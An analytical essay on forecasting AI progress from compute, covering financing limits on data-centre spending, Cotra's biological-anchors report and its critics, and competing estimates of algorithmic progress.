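Every way around a shortage of power or chips costs money, so these limits depend partly on finance. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's consensus forecast for that year's capital spending on AI rose from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The IEA points out that investment by five technology companies, most of it in data centres, now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production.

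Until recently, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle could together pay for construction with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving the group with no free cash flow, the money left after investment. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow over 12 months fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion. On Epoch's trends, Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by mid-2026 and Amazon's was doing so, while Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

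Companies with negative free cash flow need outside money to keep growing at this rate, but they can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. All five were profitable when Epoch did its analysis. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports, and Amazon has sold bonds.

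If outsiders refused to provide more money, growth in new chip capacity would slow but not stop. Spending growth of 70% a year and a 49% annual improvement in price-performance together imply that new capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which matches its actual growth. If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, at 23%, the factor would be 1.8. Spending growth has to slow eventually, because four more years at 70% would take spending from the $730 billion forecast for 2026 to $6 trillion, about a fifth of the present American economy.

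Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing isn't a bottleneck yet. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors still lent nearly $50 billion for the programme, with about $35 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and the other $15 billion for five data centres.

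Most of the lenders had protection, however. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the debt Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Lenders will evidently take some risk on an AI company's future, but at a considerably higher interest rate.

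Broadcom and Google are also suppliers to the project, so they are guaranteeing purchases of their own products. This works while AI revenue keeps growing, but if it fell, the guarantors would lose sales just as their guarantees came due. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion, and even a company of Broadcom's size couldn't easily guarantee most of that.

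An article in The Information already calls capital the main bottleneck and cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, a 10 GW cluster would cost $500 billion, well above the $200 billion for hardware in Epoch's 2025 report.

### Limits that forbid and limits that delay

A limit *forbids* a training run if nobody could overcome it with the time and money people might realistically spend, and *delays* the run if it only slows progress towards it. Of the four constraints in Epoch's 2024 study, latency comes closest to forbidding a run, because signals can't travel faster than light. But latency starts to matter only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 15 times the 2030 target, and engineers could raise that limit with different network designs. Grid queues and shortages of turbines, memory and packaging are delays, because people know how to add capacity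 and high prices encourage them to do so.

A lack of money can delay growth or cap it. If investors lost confidence, they could stop a project that was physically possible, though others could revive it later. A large enough training run would also cost more than any company or government would pay, but nobody knows how large that is.

Suppose the largest possible training run in December 2026 is the 100-day run on Colossus 2, at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. How soon developers could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP then depends on how fast training compute grows.

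| Growth in training compute | Basis for the rate | Date for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | recent trend in training | early 2029 |
| 2.5-fold a year | recent trend in new chips | late 2030 |
| 1.8-fold a year | spending grows only with cash flow | early 2033 |
| 1.7-fold a year | the IEA's outlook for electricity | mid-2033 |

The slowest case reaches the target about four years after the fastest. The gap would be wider for a larger target. A run 100 times larger than the first would come about three years after it at fivefold annual growth, but more than eight years after it at 1.7-fold. Developers would still eventually reach the target at any of these rates.

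### How far a slowdown would postpone capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to estimate how much a delay in computing would delay AI capabilities. They measure capability by "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

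Their model has two parts. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is physical training compute. Researchers raise the algorithmic gain A by running experiments, which use an amount of computing X:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ how much extra experiments help. If C and X both grow at a steady rate g, then A eventually grows at (λ/β) × g, and so

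growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Both the horizon and computing grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant. It follows that if the growth of computing halves, so does the growth of the horizon. A slowdown hurts twice, because developers train smaller models and also discover fewer improvements.

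To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are built with nearly the same methods, so differences in their ability should come from compute. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. This supports treating γ as constant, but two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

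Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Spending in these projections grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that chips keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, AI manages month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because systems reach that level later and more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

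*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, includes a simpler calculation. If the doubling time became twice as long, AI would become able to complete month-long tasks 4.8 years later. If the study had overestimated current horizons by a factor of two, the date would move by only 0.6 years, or one doubling. A lasting change in the growth rate therefore matters much more than even a large error in measuring current ability. The study predicts that limits on computing will slow progress somewhat and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss.

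Whitfill and colleagues also tested some of their assumptions. When they let human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% before. Letting γ fall as compute increases had a much larger effect, raising the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. There were signs of such a fall in the largest models.

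An even more important assumption is that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more computing. If they can, the forecast holds only until they begin to do so. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their OpenAI scenario as mainly illustrative. The scenario is already somewhat dated, since Anthropic's spending on computing is now growing faster than OpenAI's, and a forecast based on one company can miss whether its rivals are slowing down.

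## Dating AGI from the compute it is thought to need

Forecasts of chips, power and money estimate how much computing a developer could buy by some date. To turn that into a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs R, the amount of computing AGI would require. Nobody can measure R before an AGI exists, so forecasters have usually guessed it from the human brain.

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed at about 10¹³ FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to be that fast. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022), computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. One explanation is that Moravec counted only the computing needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2023.

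Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the computing needed for training. In 2020 she shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became known as "biological anchors", and warned that many of its numbers were still "in flux". To forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, she estimated when a developer could afford the computing to train one such model. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI, though Alexander thinks such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

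### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra estimated R as the FLOP that training would take with 2020 methods, so 2020 is the base year for effective compute. She started from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and considered several ways it might relate to the compute needed to train an AI.

The *lifetime anchor* assumes that training an AGI takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. That is only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra thought this was too low, partly because engineered things tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and raised the figure to 10²⁸.

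The *evolution anchor* adds up the computation done by every animal's nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by roughly 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The per-animal figure is for a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

Three *neural network anchors* use the brain only to set the size of the finished model. Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times the brain's computing rate, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and from the way data needs had grown with model size, she estimated that it would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example takes H seconds of the model's experience, training takes

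10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP

Cotra worked with ranges instead of single values, and her results centred on about 10³⁰ × H.

H is the task horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. If it could learn to run a company only by running companies and seeing which ones survived, each example might take years. Cotra didn't know which case was more realistic, so she used a short horizon (up to 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years). Epoch AI reports that she considered the task horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

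The *genome anchor* assumes a model that computes at the brain's rate but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched for compact genomes that could grow into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Alexander points out that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times longer than ours.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, includes Cotra's central estimates and her assumptions about how much improvements in methods could reduce them. The weights are the probabilities she gave to each anchor.

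| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Time for better methods to halve it | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
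| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

### From the requirement to a date

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

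A simplified version of her calculation for the medium-horizon network shows how this leads to a date. By 2040, spending would reach about $180 billion and a dollar would buy 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which allows a run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better methods would by then have cut the requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so developers would have about a sixth of the computing they needed. Growth would then slow, because better methods would have reached their assumed limit and spending would be nearing 1% of GDP.

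Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that the computing would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Even with enough computing, developers could run short of data or governments could intervene, but researchers could also find a cheaper route. She judged that these possibilities roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. In her sensitivity analysis, the most aggressive plausible median was 2040, which she adopted as her own in 2022.

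### Davidson's revision

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Cotra had treated the pace of AI research as unaffected by AI itself until transformative AI arrives. Davidson points out that weaker systems could do part of the work of designing chips and finding better algorithms before then, so each generation would help produce the next one sooner.

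In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines AGI as an AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks. He estimates that training it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his model, the median time to cross this gap is three years. Without the feedback from AI speeding up its own development, it would take more than seven years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year.

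This moved the median date for AGI from the early 2050s to 2043, according to Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Davidson kept Cotra's basic method of comparing the compute available with the compute AGI is thought to need, so his forecast had many of the same weaknesses.

### How the forecasts compared with the data

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data, and in February 2026 Alexander used the results to assess Cotra's forecast as well. He reports that the two models had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, while the data gave 10.7-fold. (Crox's own comparison, which used the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, was even less favourable: about 2.5-fold against 12-fold.)

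On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. The models used a rate of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI found that methods became three times as efficient each year. That difference accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the annual growth rate. The other inputs together account for a further factor of 1.3, partly because the models left out the growing length of training runs.

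Cotra's forecast of physical compute was accurate. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar), which is also EPRI's estimate for Grok-3.

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied mainly on one study of programs that classify photographs. In that study, the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Her argument was reasonable, but even 1.7-fold was far below the threefold growth that occurred, and the adjustment widened the gap.

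Crox updated the growth rates in Davidson's model and also lowered R, its compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then cut R from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a rough judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average over a range of assumptions was 2030. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers, and concludes that correcting one or two parameters would have made the original forecast look prescient. This overstates the effect of the growth rates, because the 2030 date also depends on the lower requirement.

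No one yet knows whether Cotra's forecast of 2050 was wrong. Epoch's data can show that her inputs were too low, but Alexander judges her final date mainly by comparing it with newer forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Progress since her forecast makes a date in the 2050s look very late for most definitions of AGI, but this is weaker evidence than an actual arrival date would be.

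### Growth rates and requirements

Alexander puts GPT-3 about 12 orders of magnitude from AGI, roughly the gap between 10²³ FLOP and the medium-horizon estimate. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap, and two others, at constant growth rates.

| Orders of magnitude to cross | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
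| 15 | 27.0 | 14.6 |

With 2020 as the starting year, the middle row gives a date of about 2042 at the slower growth rate and 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow down. Making the requirement a thousand times larger or smaller moves the date by 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one. Compute grows by 15 orders of magnitude at the faster rate in less time than it grows by 9 at the slower rate, so the error in the growth rate mattered more than a millionfold error in R would have.

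Alexander infers that the choice of anchor doesn't matter very much. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the result. That seems right for the median, but the choice still matters for estimating how early or late AGI might plausibly come. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a difference of 13 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 23 years at the slower rate and nearly 13 at the faster one.

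The requirement also matters more if growth slows. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then, and that it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in computing for pretraining, the main stage of training on text. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then only doubles each year, it would cross 12 orders of magnitude in about 2036 and 15 in about 2046. The same thousandfold error in R would then shift the date by ten years, compared with 2.9 years if fast growth continues.

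### Whether the brain is any guide

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, which Alexander's first review quotes at length. He thought that brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. In his view, people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they understand neither brains nor AI systems well enough to notice the difference.

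Cotra had some evidence for a looser connection. Her colleague Paul Christiano had compared natural and engineered versions of various things and found that the engineered ones were usually two to three orders of magnitude less energy-efficient. If such gaps are similar across fields, researchers could use the brain to estimate the size of an AI to within a few orders of magnitude. A defender of the method in the 2025 discussion admitted that support for this was "very small and fragile", and wanted more comparisons and a check that the gap stays the same over time. The defender still thought that biological anchors, though a poor way to predict timelines, were better than the alternatives.

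The lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has now been partly tested. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it passed that anchor's 10²⁸ in about 2025. Systems built since then meet some definitions of AGI but not the stricter ones, so 10²⁸ was probably too low for those. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon estimate in about 2028. The higher anchors are much harder to check. If AGI arrives early, that will show the evolution anchor was far too high, but if it doesn't, the cause could be something other than too little compute.

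Alexander also argues that the short horizon can't be enough for AGI, because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But he confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's H is how much experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training, whereas Alexander uses the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which gives them feedback almost immediately, yet they can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests short-horizon training can produce more capable models than Cotra feared, which would make her higher estimates of R too high.

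A critic who replied to Alexander three days later thought the worm calculation should have been a warning about the whole report. Rough estimates work when each guess is nearly right. If someone multiplies five quantities and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. Averaging several answers can also help if each is reasonable. But if the method behind them has no connection to how AI development works, averaging only hides the problem, and the fact that two absurd estimates cancel out is no reason to trust the ones in between.

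The critic is right that cancellation isn't evidence, but that doesn't make the middle estimates worthless. Cotra based them on observed relationships between the size of neural networks and the data they need, which have nothing to do with worms. Their weakest input is still the link between the brain's computing and an AI's, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that link.

### Whether methods change too much to extrapolate

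Yudkowsky's other main argument was that AI advances through new methods, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. When he applied Cotra's rate to the past, it seemed to imply that the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program using only 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first reached that level. This is very hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers.

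Defenders of the claim that growth in computing drives progress answered that each method has a range in which more computing helps, and that new methods extend the range. Christiano looked at chess programs. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship could have won using about a fiftieth of the computing. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware contributed more by that measure. But nobody could have matched the programs of 2015 by running 1995 software on more hardware. The defense therefore works only if researchers keep finding methods that can use more computing.

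Alexander argues that the relationships between computing and performance have mostly held since 2020, and that no new approach has made them irrelevant. A critic answers that reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer, are exactly the kind of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT model used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index also nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. Alexander knows about the change but thinks it is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

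Cotra and Yudkowsky are each partly right. Developers built reasoning models on top of large networks trained on text, rather than replacing those networks as Yudkowsky's argument might have led one to expect. But Cotra's model did not include the computing a system does while answering, and a forecaster who watched only training compute would have missed much of the progress since 2024.

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date for AGI was probably too late, because people would spend the next thirty years looking for better methods. An obvious reply was that Moravec's date had been too early, and that a new method might need more computing. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error but partly for the wrong reason, since existing methods improved faster than expected.

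Yudkowsky's own dates are harder to score because he gave them half-jokingly. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In the 2025 discussion, one participant took Yudkowsky's median to be 2028 to 2030, and gave a 55% chance that an AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy alone would exist by 2037. The participant noted that if it comes after that, Cotra's forecast will have been closer than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly been saying that nobody knew.

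### Whether the answer hung on one or two numbers

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the report was a complicated way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the amount people can afford will eventually exceed any requirement, even the compute needed to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper.

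Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's Law but right that the result could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. The arithmetic supports the second point, since changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 30% a year to tripling each year, cuts the time to cross 12 orders of magnitude from 21.6 years to about 13. Moore's Law could still matter if R is near the top of Cotra's range and spending stops growing.

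The problem was surprisingly easy to miss, given that Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet for trying out their own assumptions. In 2022 Alexander used it to test faster algorithmic progress, but he also made computing get cheaper more slowly, cut the limit on spending to a tenth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't "really do much". But some of them pushed the date earlier and others pushed it later, so the test couldn't show how much any one of them mattered. He also assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every 1.5 years, whereas a threefold annual gain would halve it in under eight months.

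Marius Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, made a related criticism in about 2022. Cotra had used a wide distribution for R but single values for how fast computing would get cheaper and methods would improve, which Hobbhahn said made the forecast overconfident. He also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. Of all the objections, Hobbhahn's has held up best. If the growth rate could be anything from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year, the date for crossing 12 orders of magnitude is uncertain by ten years even if R is known exactly. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as the current median forecast.

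### What hardware trends contributed

The case for this kind of forecasting is that Cotra correctly predicted something that looked hard to predict. In 2020 she extended trends in prices and spending to forecast billion-dollar training runs, which sounded extravagant at the time. Because she kept the inputs separate, Crox could also identify the wrong one and replace it, which would have been impossible if she had given only a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, kept her framework but argued for a much lower compute requirement, and reportedly reached an even chance of AGI by 2030.

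That example also supports the opposite view. Someone in the 2025 discussion asked why, if the same framework can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then choose the parameters. The suspicion has some basis, since Yudkowsky cited "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AGI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. But Moravec and Kurzweil had each chosen dates 22 years ahead, and Cotra used about the only suitable study of algorithmic progress she could find. Neither fact settles whether she would have looked harder for mistakes if the answer had been more surprising.

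Moravec and Cotra both forecast hardware growth well. Moravec's date for human-level AI was still too early because he left out training. Cotra's now looks too late because she underestimated how quickly researchers would improve their methods. Forecasters today could repeat Cotra's mistake by relying on hardware limits to argue that AGI is far off, or Moravec's by extending the current growth in effective compute to an assumed requirement, R. They can correct the growth rate with new data every year, but they still have to estimate R from comparisons with brains or, like Crox, from guesses about how much of the work AI can already do.

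## How better algorithms change the calculation

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace hers. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Part of this spread is statistical uncertainty, but researchers also use the term "algorithmic progress" for different quantities.

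### Measuring progress at a fixed level of ability

Researchers often report algorithmic progress as a halving time. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halves every h months, methods become 2^(12/h) times as efficient each year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

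MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses scores on a set of ten benchmarks instead of errors in predicting text. For each score, Scher recorded every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through those models. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

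Other researchers track the price of running a finished model. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper chips and tougher competition. They looked only at open models, which leave little room for profit because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in price was about threefold a year.

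Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) later estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

| Source | What falls | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | training compute for a given error in predicting text | 2.8-fold |
| Scher | training compute for a given benchmark score | 16- to 60-fold |
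| Gundlach and colleagues | price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, without cheaper hardware and competition | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold |

Prices also fall faster at higher levels of ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In an example from Epoch AI, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

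### Why the estimates differ

The price figures are relevant to whether an AGI would be cheap enough to use. They can't be used to estimate A, the algorithmic gain in the formula for effective compute, because A applies to training.

Scher's figures do concern training, but they measure how quickly developers catch up with a level someone else has already reached. Latecomers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. The first developer to build an AGI will have no existing AGI to distill, so catch-up rates are a better guide to how quickly others could follow than to the first developer's progress.

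Catch-up can also look faster than it was when the first model to reach a score level used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The trend line for that level fell 30,000-fold a year, which is absurd, since methods don't improve that much in a week. But when Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

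The agreement between some of these estimates should not be reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the 8-month halving, the threefold fall in prices and Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year describe different things. Amodei's figure may count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who multiplies it by the growth in chips will overstate effective compute, because utilisation is only back where it started.

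Estimates based on past models have a deeper problem. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimates attribute part of the methods' effect to the data and understate algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less to outperform competitors, the estimates overstate progress.

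Whitfill simulated this with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and quality of methods made the rate look like 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 made it look like 93%. To guess which way the real bias runs, he looked at β, the exponent that describes how much extra data reduces error. The estimated rate of progress is

rate = β_year / β

where β_year describes how quickly error falls over time with the amount of data held fixed. Experiments that keep the method constant put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate was about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the rate is about nine times too high, and efficiency doubles every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues put the difference down to the size of the models in their data.

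Ho says the criticism could be "devastating" for his own paper, but he still thinks rapid progress is likely because several methods support that conclusion. His best guess is about tenfold progress a year, including training after the main text-prediction stage, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows how long effective compute would take, at rates within that range, to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, the gap Alexander saw between GPT-3 and AGI.

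| Algorithmic progress per year | Physical compute grows 5-fold a year | Physical compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 years | 40 years |
| 10-fold | 7 years | 12 years |
| 50-fold | 5 years | 7 years |

The figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that methods would improve just as fast if nobody had more compute to run them on. If so, better methods could make up for a shortage of chips.

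### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Individually, most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, well below the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

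Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Before 2017, developers mostly used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. For an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a harder one 29 times less. Extrapolating to the training compute of typical notable models, the team put the advantage at about 77-fold in 2017 and 352-fold in 2023, when such a model used about 10²² FLOP. (GPT-4 used more than a thousand times as much.)

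Correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data also helped larger runs more, and by 2023 it gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's Law would bring.

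To see how this can mislead a forecaster, take a new method that is worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000× at 10²⁵, an illustration from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If the gain f rises smoothly with training compute C, then

f(C) = 2 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.27

and the effective compute, measured by the old method, is C × f(C).

| Training compute with the new method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) |
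|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 45 | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10²⁸ |

Suppose a developer adopts the method once, never improves it, and increases training compute fivefold a year. The gain over the old method grows by a factor of 5^0.27, or 1.54, each year. Someone tracking effective compute would report algorithmic progress of 54% a year, although the method had not changed. If growth in compute slowed to 1.7-fold a year, the apparent progress would fall to 15%, and if compute stopped growing, it would fall to zero. A university group that could never afford more than 10¹⁵ FLOP would gain only a factor of two.

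The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and by 0% compared with ordinary transformers. Cotra's base year was 2020, when developers already had transformers, so a correction to her forecast should not count the gain from replacing LSTMs. Excluding that gain from the 3,360-fold total leaves an improvement of about tenfold between 2017 and 2023, or roughly 45% a year. This rate is much closer to Cotra's assumption than to threefold a year, though it excludes gains from better data and later stages of training.

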